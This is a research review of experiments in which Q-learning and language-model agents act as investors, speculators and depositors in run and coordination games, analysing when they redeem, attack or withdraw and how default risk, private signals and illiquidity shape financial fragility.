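The precise value of θ could distinguish between the two rules. Anand and colleagues give it as 0.57 in a list of break-even numbers for the LLM investors, and the number beside it is correct for exactly 0.57. If the Q-learners also faced 0.57, their staying there would favour the coin-toss rule, under which staying pays 1.02, over the equal-likelihood rule, under which it pays 0.997. A less liquid fund would provide a clearer test. With λ at 0.35, the top of the range in Anand and colleagues' other runs, the two rules' cutoffs would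 be 0.585 and 0.607, on either side of the test value 0.60.

Theory gives some reason to expect learners' behavior to match the coin-toss rule. Maruta and Okada (2007), in *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, studied players who adapt to past play and sometimes make mistakes. With many players and two actions, the equilibrium this process selects often depends heavily on the payoffs players get when the group is almost evenly divided. The coin-toss rule also puts nearly all its weight on those cases.

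### Two speculators attacking a currency

With two players, the rules coincide, so there is no question of which one learners follow. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) studied two Q-learners that decide whether to attack a currency peg. Attacking costs 18, and a successful attacker gains θ, which here represents the pressure on the peg. Not attacking pays nothing. A joint attack succeeds when θ is above 0, and a lone attack only when θ is at least 100. When θ is between 18 and 100, both attacking and neither attacking are equilibria.

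A speculator who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not expects to earn θ/2 − 18 by attacking, so attacking is risk-dominant when θ is above 36. Yang held θ fixed and ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters. Each session ended when neither learner's preferred action had changed for 10,000 episodes, or when the session reached a maximum length. Both learners ended up attacking in more than half of the sessions once θ passed about 36. Well above that point, nearly all sessions ended in an attack, and below it attacks were rare.

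This result depends on the algorithm's settings. Yang's main experiment used a learning rate of 0.01. At 0.1, the rate that Anand and colleagues use, the cutoff rose to about 40, so the learners skipped some attacks that the risk-dominance rule recommends. When exploration faded very quickly, they hardly ever coordinated on an attack. According to Yang, they soon learned that not attacking yields zero and had little chance to discover anything better.

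A high learning rate probably matters more with two players than with thirty. At θ = 36, attacking pays −18 or 18 depending on the other speculator's choice, so a few unlucky episodes can make attacking look bad to a learner that weights recent experience heavily. In the fund, the random choices of the other 29 investors largely average out, so the payoff from staying typically varies by only about 0.03 near the cutoff.

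A theory with two equilibria does not assign probabilities to them, so it does not support Yang's claim that they are equally likely and that the Q-learners are therefore biased towards the crisis. Human behaviour is a more useful benchmark than a rate of 50 per cent. In an experiment by Kim and Palfrey, which Yang cites, pairs of people made the same choice only about 60 per cent of the time, and about a fifth of those matching pairs chose the risky action. Even this comparison favours the learners, because they play the same opponent for thousands of episodes at a constant θ.

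The currency attack and the fund also differ in which action is safe: doing nothing for speculators, but redeeming for investors. The same cautious learner therefore protects the currency peg but helps to start a run on the fund.

### Other learners in the stag hunt

Computer scientists have often seen independent learners, which treat the other players as part of their environment, settle on the safe equilibrium. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) reports that pairs of such learners end up at the risk-dominant outcome when the payoff from hunting alone is low enough. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) found that independent learners missed the high-payoff outcome in every replicate of a two-agent Stag Hunt on an 8-by-8 grid. A learner given a moderate number of examples of successful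 hunting often reached that outcome.

The result also depends on how much a player loses by hunting stag alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) trained agents with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Bichler and colleagues also tested. Two stag hunters earned 4 each, and a lone hunter lost between 5 and 100. With a loss of 5, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the probability that the other player also hunts stag is above 86 per cent. With a loss of 100, that probability must be above 99 per cent. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the loss grew.

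Coordination is harder in the stag hunt than in the fund game. At θ = 0.70, an investor earns more by staying unless at least 27 of the other 29 leave, so random early play leads learners to stay. The Q-learners' success in most of the middle region is therefore consistent with the failures in the stag hunt.

Other studies show that the algorithm's design can change which equilibrium learners reach. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), one parameter sets how risk-averse the learners are. The least risk-averse learners reached the stag equilibrium, with a combined return of about 60, while the most risk-averse reached the hare equilibrium, with a combined return of about 20. The risk-averse learners lost much less when their partner behaved erratically. *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* adds a choice of partner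 to the stag hunt and finds that either equilibrium can emerge, depending on factors such as how quickly players change their strategies. The risk-dominant equilibrium is thus a reasonable first guess for simple independent learners, but their settings can lead them to the other one.

### What the language models expected of each other

The LLM investors had no early random play to guide them. To find out why they disagreed, Anand and colleagues had a separate language model read each investor's reasoning and identify the belief about others that decided its choice. A second step sorted the answers into categories. At θ = 0.55, they found four:

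- Some investors expected the others to coordinate on the outcome that is best for everyone. They stayed.
- Some expected the others to coordinate on the safe outcome. They redeemed.
- Some assumed that each of the others was equally likely to redeem or stay. They redeemed.
- Some formed no belief and chose the action with the best worst case. They redeemed.

Each of these choices is correct given the investor's belief. The investors also calculated the break-even number of redeemers correctly at each θ, so their disagreement did not come from arithmetic mistakes. They could not tell from the prompt which belief was right.

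These beliefs also suggest how redemptions should fall as θ rises. An investor who expects everyone to stay will stay once θ reaches 0.5. One who expects the others to toss coins should switch from redeeming to staying at 0.558, as the Q-learners do, and one who prepares for the worst should redeem until 0.764. Anand and colleagues found that more investors expected the efficient outcome at higher values of θ, but a noticeable share remained pessimistic or undecided throughout the middle region. Outside that region, where investors need no belief about others, nearly all reported none.

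The perfect match between beliefs and choices is weaker evidence than it looks. The language model that extracted the beliefs was told what each investor had decided and instructed to find the belief that led to that decision. A reader who knows the answer can usually find a passage that supports it, especially in a long text that considers several scenarios. The instructions for sorting the beliefs also listed standard categories, so the four types of belief did not come from the texts alone. A fairer test would hide the decision from the extracting model and then try to predict it from the stated belief.

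The disagreement does not establish genuine strategic reasoning, though Anand and colleagues also argue that it does. They reason that a model retrieving a known solution would give the same answer each time, but textbooks discuss payoff dominance, worst-case reasoning and random opponents, and a model could retrieve a different one of these on each call. The temperature was set to zero, and Anand and colleagues attribute the different answers to tiny numerical variations between calls. The model's choice at θ = 0.55 is evidently close to a tipping point, which could be true whether the model is recalling or reasoning.

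### Taking the fund out of the prompt

Anand and colleagues tested two other prompts. A narrative version kept the fund but replaced the formula with a story in which each investor had put in $100,000, along with a description of how early redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a discount. Redemptions did not differ significantly from those under the original prompt, so the model can apparently work out the incentives without an equation.

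The second version removed the fund and described participants choosing between "Action A" and "Action B", with the same payoffs as redeeming and staying. The investors still disagreed in the middle region, but fewer of them chose the action equivalent to redeeming, and more expected the others to coordinate on the efficient outcome.

Anand and colleagues suspect that talk of money triggers a caution that language models acquire from training on human feedback. Redeeming is the safe choice, so a more cautious investor would redeem more often. Two of their findings count against this explanation. The LLM investors barely reacted to an added risk of default, which should have driven cautious investors away. Removing the fund also changed what the investors expected others to do, whereas greater caution could raise redemptions without changing those expectations.

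Another possible explanation is the wording. "Redeem" and "mutual fund" may lead a model to assign a higher probability to a run because its training text contains many accounts of investor runs, whereas "Action A" has no such associations. The narrative prompt included both dollar amounts and a fund, so a prompt that kept the dollar amounts but described something other than a fund could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of money.

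### Architecture or feedback?

Anand and colleagues conclude that the architecture of AI investors is a first-order determinant of financial stability. In an interview in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik says that changing only the type of agent can lead to completely different outcomes. The experiment shows that the two set-ups produce different outcomes, but the agents differ in more than their architecture:

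| | Q-learning investor | LLM investor |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the payoff formula | No | Yes |
| Sees what its choices earned | Yes, over 500,000 episodes | No |
| Can adjust to the other investors | Yes | No |

The lack of feedback could account for much of the disagreement among the LLM investors. Thirty people given the same instructions and one choice each, without talking, might also disagree. If the game were repeated, investors who earned less would see that the other choice had paid more, and some would presumably switch. The Q-learners had hundreds of thousands of opportunities to do this. LLM agents can also receive feedback, as they did in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments, where they were given a table of past prices and profits.

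A fair comparison of the two architectures would require giving both kinds of agent the same information. Researchers could show LLM investors the results of earlier rounds and see whether they still split. They could also give the Q-learners the payoff formula, so that each could calculate what both actions would have paid in each episode. Anand and colleagues suggest letting language models update their beliefs through repeated play.

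Each side of the comparison also covers a narrow range of designs. All the LLM investors in the main experiment are copies of one model, and their redemptions fell when the prompt no longer mentioned a fund. In Yang's game, changing a Q-learner's learning rate or exploration moved the cutoff or ended attacks almost entirely. So an investor's settings or instructions can change the outcome even when its architecture stays the same.

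## The redemption game with default risk and private signals

Anand and colleagues then changed the redemption game so that in some simulations the fund could default at random, and in others each investor saw only a private estimate of θ. Default risk led the Q-learners to redeem from funds strong enough to survive a full run, although it should not affect investors who care about average payoffs. Private estimates brought the LLM investors, who had disagreed when θ was known, close to the theoretical prediction.

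### Why default should not matter

With default risk, θ is the probability that the fund succeeds. If the fund succeeds, an investor who stays receives the payoff from the earlier formula with θ = 1. If it defaults, that investor receives nothing. An investor who redeems still receives 1.

When θ = 0.8 and nobody else redeems, staying pays 2 four times out of five, an average of 1.60. Without default risk, it paid 1.60 every time. If all 29 others redeem, staying averages 1.05 in both versions, still more than 1. A risk-neutral investor, who compares only averages, should therefore stay at θ = 0.8 whatever the others do, as before.

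With default risk, the LLM investors' redemptions hardly changed. The Q-learners, which had switched from redeeming to staying at just above 0.55 without it, now switched at about 0.85. Between 0.764 and about 0.85, they redeemed even though staying is better however many others redeem.

### Five defaults in a row

Anand and colleagues explain this by the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001) took the term, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner that avoids whatever has gone badly stops collecting evidence about it. It therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, as Denrell puts it in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*.

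Consider a Q-learner at θ = 0.8 whose fellow investors all stay. Its estimate for staying hovers around 1.60. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default multiplies the estimate by 0.9:

1.60 → 1.44 → 1.30 → 1.17 → 1.05 → 0.94.

After five straight defaults, the investor's estimate of the payoff from staying is below 1, and it starts to redeem. Redeeming always pays 1, which gives it no reason to switch back, so it stays again only when it explores. By episode 300,000 it chooses at random 5 per cent of the time, and half of those choices are to redeem. If each of the 25 values of θ comes up equally often, the investor tries staying at θ = 0.8 about once in 1,000 episodes.

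The probability of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but each value of θ comes up about 20,000 times during training. The table shows how often an investor that always stayed would see enough defaults in a row to deter it from staying.

| θ | Average payoff from staying | Straight defaults needed | Such runs in 20,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 4 | 59 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 5 | 5 |
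| 0.85 | 1.70 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 6 | 0.02 |

These counts somewhat understate the danger, because a shorter run is enough when the estimate is already low. Even so, they drop from several to almost none between 0.80 and 0.90, the range where the simulated investors switched.

Strategic complementarity makes it harder for investors to return to staying after defaults. When the fund defaults, everyone who stayed loses at the same time, so several defaults in a row can lead all thirty investors to redeem. Suppose one of them, who estimates the payoff from staying at 0.94, later tries staying and the fund succeeds. If the others had stayed, the payoff of 2 would raise the estimate to 1.05 and the investor would stay again. If the others have all redeemed, the payoff is only 1.31, the estimate rises to 0.98, and the investor keeps redeeming, because it needs a second success before the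 next default to switch back.

Where staying is the better choice whatever the others do, universal redemption is not an equilibrium. Anand and colleagues nevertheless describe the outcome as coordination on redeeming, and *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the ECB, calls it a "lose-lose" equilibrium. A single investor could also redeem by mistake, since the five-default calculation involves nobody else. Anand and colleagues report a test with one active investor, but only without default risk. Repeating it with default risk would show how much of the excess comes from other investors and how much from each learner's own error.

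### Is it a general property of such learners?

A proof by Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, suggests that the bias is common. They study an ε-greedy learner that tracks each action's average payoff. One action always pays 0, and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both actions pay 0 on average, but the probability that the learner chooses the safe one approaches one, even though nobody programmed it to dislike risk. In one simulation, the learner avoided the risky action for a long time although it paid slightly more on average.

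That learner eventually finds the better action for two reasons. It gives equal weight to all past payoffs, so a late run of bad luck barely changes its average. Its exploration also fades slowly enough that the number of random trials grows without limit. The mistake can be permanent for the fund's investors because they forget old payoffs at a constant rate, and their exploration fades so fast that each would make only about 100,000 random choices even if training continued forever.

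Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections. One gives extra weight to payoffs from actions the learner was unlikely to choose, so a rare successful trial counts for more. The other adds a bonus to the estimate of any action the learner has neglected. Both would encourage the investors to try staying again, but nobody has tested either in this game.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) find that the same kind of error can let Q-learning traders earn more than competitive profits. The error is "over-pruning", in which traders give up on strategies too early. A trader that abandons aggressive orders leaves more profit for its rivals, so traders all gain when they all do this. In the redemption game, an investor that gives up on staying hurts those who remain, because its redemption forces the fund to sell assets at a loss.

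### Slower learning, smaller losses and an illiquid fund

If unlucky streaks are the cause, a learner that gives each payoff less weight should do better. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, five straight defaults lower the estimate only from 1.60 to 1.52. It would take 47 in a row to push it below 1, which is extremely unlikely.

Anand and colleagues varied the learning rate at θ = 0.8. At every rate, the investors first learned to stay. The fast learners then drifted back to redeeming, and at the highest rate everyone ended up redeeming. The slowest learners kept redemptions near zero for all 500,000 episodes. Denrell and March predicted this in 2001, and also predicted that slow learners would take longer to abandon an action that really is bad.

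Anand and colleagues conclude that slow learning only postpones the problem. This is true in principle, since any run of defaults will occur eventually, but at a learning rate of 0.01 the wait would be far longer than any realistic training. Their results do suggest that an investor could be better off stopping training early, because the fast learners reached profitable behaviour and then lost it by continuing to learn. Critics of the pricing experiments had the opposite concern, that Q-learners needed too many rounds to reach profitable behaviour.

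A second test changed what investors receive in a default while keeping the average payoff the same. If the fund pays Y per unit in a default, it pays 2 − Y(1 − θ)/θ otherwise. With θ = 0.8 and Y = 0.75, an investor who stays in a fund without redemptions receives 0.75 in a default and 1.81 otherwise, which still averages 1.60. It now takes twelve straight defaults to push the estimate below 1, and the chance of that is about 1 in 240 million.

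As Y rose from 0 to 0.75, the point at which the Q-learners switched to staying fell by about 20 percentage points, to below 0.764, so they no longer redeemed where staying is dominant. They still redeemed over part of the middle region, where a run is an equilibrium. This drop is the best evidence for the hot stove explanation, because only the spread of the payoffs changed.

The third test was whether the result depends on redemption being perfectly safe. All investors were now active, and the fund could run out of money. It paid redeemers in order until its assets were gone, which with λ = 0.25 happens once four fifths of investors have been paid. Redemptions became more common even though they were now risky, with the switching point rising from about 0.85 to 0.95. In a full run the last fifth of redeemers get nothing, but anyone who stays is certain to get nothing, so the estimated value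 of staying falls more than that of redeeming.

The equilibria also changed, so that increase is not clear evidence of a stronger learning bias. If everyone else redeems from this fund, an investor who stays receives zero however high θ is, while one who redeems receives 0.80 on average. Universal redemption is therefore an equilibrium at every θ, and staying is never dominant. The earlier Q-learners contradicted theory by redeeming at θ = 0.8, but redeeming at that θ is consistent with equilibrium in this game.

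### Why the language models ignored default

For the LLM investors, Anand and colleagues changed one line of the prompt so that staying paid the fund's full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The models multiplied the payoff by its probability and otherwise reasoned as before. The mix of beliefs about other investors that Anand and colleagues extracted from this reasoning also hardly changed. At eleven of the twelve listed values of θ, the number of redeemers at which the models were indifferent between staying and redeeming matched the theoretical value. At the twelfth, 0.55, it averaged 13.6 instead of 13.3.

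The model was told to maximise its return but not how to treat risk, and it chose to compare averages. A cautious investor could reasonably have preferred a certain payoff of 1. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) finds the same behaviour in simple gambles. It compares the choices of 20 language models between pairs of uncertain payoffs with those of a calculator that always picks the higher average. The correlations with the calculator's choices were 0.86 to 1 for three leading reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, but below 0.5 for leading conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning. The irrelevance of default risk may therefore be specific to reasoning models.

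The LLM investors also had no defaults to overreact to, because each made a single decision from a description, while the Q-learners experienced thousands of defaults. Ge and colleagues partly addressed this difference by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, and DeepSeek-R1 still chose much as before. However, the model saw payoffs from both options, whatever it would have chosen. The hot stove effect arises when a learner sees only the results of its own choices. A fair test would therefore give an LLM investor a history of its own payoffs and let it continue from there.

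### How private signals remove an equilibrium

In the second experiment, investors do not know θ. Each sees a signal equal to θ plus an independent error drawn uniformly from −η to η. They know how the signals are generated and that θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Without default risk, this small change leaves only one equilibrium in the region where there used to be two.

Suppose η is 0.05. An investor whose signal is below 0.5 should redeem whatever the others do, because staying pays less than 1 on average even if nobody else leaves. An investor whose signal is exactly 0.5 should expect at least about half of the others to redeem, because each of them is equally likely to have a lower or a higher signal. Staying would then pay about 0.88, so this investor should redeem too. Once everyone works this out, investors with slightly higher signals should also redeem. The first round of this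 reasoning raises the lowest signal at which staying makes sense from 0.5 to about 0.53.

The same argument works from above. An investor with a signal over 0.764 should stay whatever the others do, so one with a slightly lower signal can expect many others to stay. The first round lowers the highest signal at which redeeming makes sense from 0.764 to about 0.71. Further rounds bring the two limits together at a single cutoff. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* uses this two-sided argument for speculators who attack a policy regime, and shows that the cutoffs of the most optimistic and most pessimistic agents converge to the same limit.

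To find the cutoff, take an investor whose signal lies exactly on it. How many of the other 29 have lower signals and will redeem? All thirty errors come from the same distribution, so this investor is equally likely to have the lowest signal, the highest or any rank in between. Every number of redeemers from 0 to 29 is therefore equally likely, which is the Laplacian belief from the previous section. Averaged over these thirty cases, the fraction in the payoff formula is 0.874. Staying and redeeming pay the same when

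0.874 × 2θ = 1, or θ = 0.572.

(The formula ignores the fact that fewer investors redeem when θ turns out to be high. With η at 0.05, allowing for this lowers the cutoff to about 0.569.)

The equilibrium is unique but inefficient. At θ = 0.55 everyone would earn 1.10 if all stayed, but most redeem because they fear that the others will. A unique prediction is useful to researchers because they can compare it with data. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), for example, uses one to estimate a model of coups d'état.

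### What investors did with their signals

With precise signals (η = 0.01), both the Q-learners and the LLM investors followed the theory closely, switching from redeeming to staying at around 0.572. With noisier signals (η = 0.05), the LLM investors still did, but the Q-learners redeemed more than predicted.

The LLM investors' reasoning became much more uniform. At θ = 0.55 and η = 0.05, all thirty expected the others to follow a threshold strategy, redeeming if their signals were below some cutoff. When θ was known, the same model had given four different answers about what others would do. Sixteen of the thirty redeemed, and Anand and colleagues attribute the split to differences in signals. The formula predicts 21 or 22 redemptions. The shortfall is close to the limit of what chance would produce, so some investors may have used a somewhat lower cutoff.

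Agreeing on a method did not always help the investors. With η = 0.01 and θ = 0.55, theory predicts that all of them redeem, but some stayed when they knew θ exactly. The LLM investors were more predictable with private signals, but they consistently ran when fundamentals were weak.

Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learners' excess redemptions to disagreement among investors. When θ is near the cutoff, investors with low signals redeem. Those who stay then earn less and lower their estimates of the payoff from staying. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the theoretical cutoff already allows for such redemptions. A mild hot stove effect could account for the rest. With η at 0.05, an investor with a signal near the cutoff may earn anything from about 0.7 to 1.25 by staying, depending on the true θ and the others' signals, and a few bad results can push its estimate below 1.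 If some investors then redeem at signals where they should stay, the others earn less by staying. If this is right, a lower learning rate should shrink the excess.

Default risk drove the Q-learners to redeem at nearly every θ, but under noisy signals redemptions settled at intermediate levels, with some investors leaving and others staying, as theory predicts near the cutoff. In their ECB summary, Anand and colleagues describe Q-learners as "unresponsive" to private signals. This seems inconsistent with the working paper, in which the Q-learners redeem more when the signals are less precise.

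### Fragility and illiquid assets

Anand and colleagues measure fragility as the average share of investors who redeem, taken over all tested values of θ above 0.5. It should rise with λ, the illiquidity of the fund's assets. The theoretical formulas give these values when η is 0.05:

| λ | Staying is dominant above | Global-game cutoff | Predicted fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.537 | 0.513 | 3% |
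| 0.15 | 0.631 | 0.541 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 0.764 | 0.572 | 12% |
| 0.35 | 0.968 | 0.607 | 19% |

As the fund becomes less liquid, the range of θ in which a run is possible grows much faster than the range in which the global game predicts one. At λ = 0.35, investors who knew θ could run at almost any value of θ, but investors with private signals should stop running once θ is a little above 0.6.

The LLM investors stayed close to the theoretical values at both levels of precision. Anand and colleagues ran this test on them only without default risk, reasoning that they had already shown default risk to be irrelevant. But they had shown this only when θ was known, so how LLM investors handle default risk and private signals together is still an open question.

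The Q-learners matched theory only with precise signals and no default risk. Noisier signals raised fragility above the prediction. When Anand and colleagues added default risk to precise signals, the Q-learners redeemed at almost every θ, so greater illiquidity (λ) could hardly raise fragility further. With default risk and noisy signals, some investors still stayed, and fragility rose steeply with λ. A regulator who looked only at how fragility responds to illiquidity could therefore mistake default risk with precise signals, the most fragile case, for a safe one.

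### Reasoning or recognition

The prompt with private signals looks a lot like a textbook exercise. It gives each investor's signal as x_i = θ + ϵ_i, with errors drawn uniformly from [−η, η], which is standard notation in papers on global games. In some of their reasoning, the models explicitly identified the problem as a global game. Anand and colleagues write that the investors "seem to recognize the structure of the underlying game".

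The models' disagreement when θ was known was taken as evidence against recall. By the same reasoning, the identical answers from all thirty investors are evidence for recall.

But a model cannot look up the number 0.572, because the number depends on the size of this fund, the number of active investors and the cost of selling assets. A model that gets close to it has to do some calculation. The model probably recognises the type of problem, recalls the method and applies it to the numbers in the prompt, as many economists would. The important question for financial stability is whether the investors would still agree if the prompt did not point to the method.

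Studies of other games give mixed evidence on how much language models depend on such cues. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a model with 9 billion parameters on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It did well on famous games, but on unnamed games with random payoffs it came close to an equilibrium in 34 per cent of cases with two actions per player and 2 per cent with five, even counting the best of four attempts. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger and writes out long calculations, so it could do much better.

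*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports less dependence on familiar wording. The researchers disguised simple games such as tic-tac-toe and Nim by rewriting the rules without changing the game itself. The models often still named the original game. They did so much less often with the heaviest disguises, but played about as well overall. This does not rule out memorised strategies, because a model may recognise a game without naming it.

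Anand and colleagues did not combine private signals with the prompt that describes a fund in a story instead of formulas. They expect beliefs would vary more if the investors were not told how the signals work. An even better test would change the game so that the familiar answer is wrong, for instance by adding a very precise signal that every investor sees. In theory, both a run and no run would then be possible again, so following the logic of the game would give no single answer. A model that only reproduces the familiar cutoff rule would keep switching near 0.572.

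### Would better information make crises more abrupt?

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use the theory of global games to predict how AI will change runs. They treat AI investors as rational and derive their predictions mathematically, without testing any AI agents. In their model, staying costs c and yields b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds the strength of the system, θ. An investor at the cutoff between staying and running considers every value of that share equally likely, so the chance of no crisis is θ, and staying is worthwhile only if θ is above c/b.

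They expect AI to matter in three ways:

- More precise private signals leave the cutoff at c/b but narrow the range in which some investors run and others stay. Runs become more sudden and more complete.
- Shared data and similar models give investors more information in common. If it is precise enough relative to their private information, a run and no run can both be equilibria again, and investors may switch between them together.
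- Speed raises the cutoff. If human investors who try to run succeed with probability p, AI investors always succeed, and a share μ of investors are AI, the cutoff is (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]. With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, it rises from 0.30 with no AI investors to 0.40 when half are AI.

The LLM investors' choices support the first prediction. In theory, investors in the fund should split when θ is between 0.522 and 0.622 if η is 0.05, but only between 0.562 and 0.582 if η is 0.01. The LLM investors did switch more sharply when η was 0.01, and at about the same θ. Signal precision also affected how much the Q-learners redeemed. Without default risk, more precise signals reduced their excess redemptions, a benefit that the model of rational investors leaves out.

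The evidence for the second prediction, that similar systems with shared data tend to move together, is weaker. When all the LLM investors knew θ, they had as much information in common as possible, but they disagreed in the region with two equilibria even though they were copies of one model with identical prompts. Their redemptions fell gradually as θ rose. They agreed more when each had different information. The Q-learners did move together when θ was known, but they always chose the same equilibrium at a given θ, so their behaviour changed abruptly but predictably.

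This is evidence against the idea that similarity alone synchronises AI investors, though only for investors who decide once and cannot watch each other. Real investors see prices and withdrawals, and what they learn from these could lead them to run at the same moment. Anand and colleagues did not test a mixture of public and private signals, the case Danielsson and Uthemann have in mind. They also could not test speed, because all their investors choose simultaneously.

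Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically in a crisis. If investors know that prices can fall only so far, a run that pays off only after a larger fall is no longer an equilibrium. The Q-learning results suggest a second reason to limit losses. Raising what the fund pays in a default from 0 to 0.75 greatly reduced redemptions, even though a lower payoff in good times kept the average payoff unchanged. The LLM investors considered only average payoffs, so they would probably not have reacted to this change.

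## Repeated bank runs among language models

An investor in the fund game decides once and never sees what the others did, but depositors at a real bank can watch it lose cash and withdraw the next day. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, built three games in which LLM agents decide round after round as the finances change. Most of the simulated banks failed, although each could have paid all its depositors in full with interest. The agents report only a probability of withdrawing and the simulator draws the actual decision, so it is less clear how much of this was panic.

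### A bank, a borrower and a crowdfunding project

In the bank game, fifteen depositors hold 15 units in total. The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, each worth 1.131 at maturity but 0.85 if sold early. A depositor who withdraws receives 1 per unit, and one who stays for all twelve rounds receives 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank pays out at most 3.75 units a round, from cash first and then by selling assets. It fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal, or if its cash and the maturity value of its assets no longer cover what it owes.

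If nobody withdraws, the bank ends with 18.18 and owes 16.71. It can pay the first 1.125 units of withdrawals from cash. Each further unit forces it to sell assets that would have been worth 1.33 at maturity, but cancels a debt of only 1.114. By this arithmetic, the bank fails once depositors have withdrawn 8.48 units, or 57 per cent of deposits. A forced sale at that point pays the remaining depositors about 0.84 per unit. As in the fund, staying is therefore better only if enough others stay.

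In the debt game, a borrower owes money to eight creditors over seven rounds. Two loans come due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due either takes repayment or extends the loan for a round and then decides again. The borrower starts with 0.2 in cash, its first asset matures in round 4, and selling assets early raises only 0.70 per unit. Two repayments before round 4 are enough to make the borrower insolvent.

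In the crowdfunding game, fifteen backers can each pledge 1 unit to a project that needs 14 units. A pledge returns 1.15 if the project launches. Until then it earns nothing, while money kept in the bank earns 3 per cent a round. If the project has not launched after nine rounds, it fails and backers get their pledges back.

### Failure rates and differences between models

Fu and colleagues ran each game five times with each of seven models, and all the agents in a run were copies of the same model. The table shows how many of the five runs succeeded when there was no commitment scheme.

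| Model | Bank survives | Borrower repays | Project launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Overall, 77 per cent of banks and 83 per cent of borrowers failed, compared with 23 per cent of crowdfunding projects. Few models were consistently cautious or trusting. DeepSeek's depositors never caused the bank to fail, but its creditors bankrupted the borrower every time. Claude's creditors usually extended their loans, while its depositors always ran and its backers never funded the project.

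Five runs are too few to rank models that differ by one or two successes. The gap between DeepSeek and the four models whose banks always failed is too large to attribute to chance, but Fu and colleagues ran DeepSeek at low reasoning effort because it often failed to finish an answer at its default setting.

People seem less likely to run on a bank like the one in Fu and colleagues' game, which needs only about 43 per cent of deposits to stay. In Arifovic, Jiang and Xu's (2011) *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, groups of ten people played a similar game repeatedly, and waiting paid off only if a large enough share of the group waited. When the required share was 50 per cent or less, all eight groups settled on no run. When it was 80 per cent or more, all eight ran. At 70 per cent, the results varied widely.

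The comparison favours people, however, for two reasons. People received a new deposit every round, so one bad round did not weaken the bank in the next. They also had more to gain from waiting. Where half the group had to wait, a person earned 2 if everyone waited, compared with 1.33 for withdrawing early. The LLM depositors earned only 11 per cent more by waiting.

### How early withdrawals spread

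Before each decision, a depositor sees the bank's cash and assets, its remaining deposits, and the share withdrawn in the last round. It cannot see who withdrew or communicate with other depositors. The prompt also contains a reminder that heavy redemptions "may indicate elevated risk".

Suppose three depositors withdraw a total of 3 units in round 1. The bank spends all its cash and sells 2.2 units of assets. It is still sound, since its remaining assets will be worth 14.56 and it owes 13.37. Depositors could withdraw another 5.5 units before it failed. But the remaining depositors' prompts now show a bank with no cash and a withdrawal rate of 20 per cent, next to the reminder about risk. If this makes them more likely to withdraw, the bank has to sell more assets, and the next prompt shows a bank in worse condition.

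The agents' reports fit this pattern. Without a commitment scheme, the average reported probability of withdrawing rose towards 53 per cent as the game went on. After a bank failed, the average kept using the last reports. Fu and colleagues did not test a prompt without the reminder, so the agents may have been reacting partly to the reminder's wording.

In the debt game, 26 of the 29 failures happened before the borrower's first asset matured. Because some creditors demanded early repayment, those whose loans came due later had little to decide.

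### Caution that adds up

Each depositor reports its probability of withdrawing as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the simulator uses that probability to decide at random whether it withdraws. Fu and colleagues chose this format to measure degrees of caution and to avoid misreading the agents' answers. A withdrawal is final, so small probabilities add up over the rounds. A depositor that reports 10 per cent every round has a 72 per cent chance of having left after twelve rounds. The depositor cannot adjust for this because the prompt does not include the current round or the total number of rounds.

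The next table shows what would happen if every depositor reported the same probability in every round. It assumes fifteen equal deposits and ignores the limit on payouts. The last column is for an easier version of the game, in which Fu and colleagues raised the assets' return to 1.18 and the bank's cash to 1.5. By the same arithmetic, that bank fails only after depositors withdraw 11.5 units.

| Reported probability | Depositors gone after 12 rounds | Main bank fails | Easier bank fails |
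|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 72% | 90% | 35% |
| 15% | 86% | nearly always | 85% |

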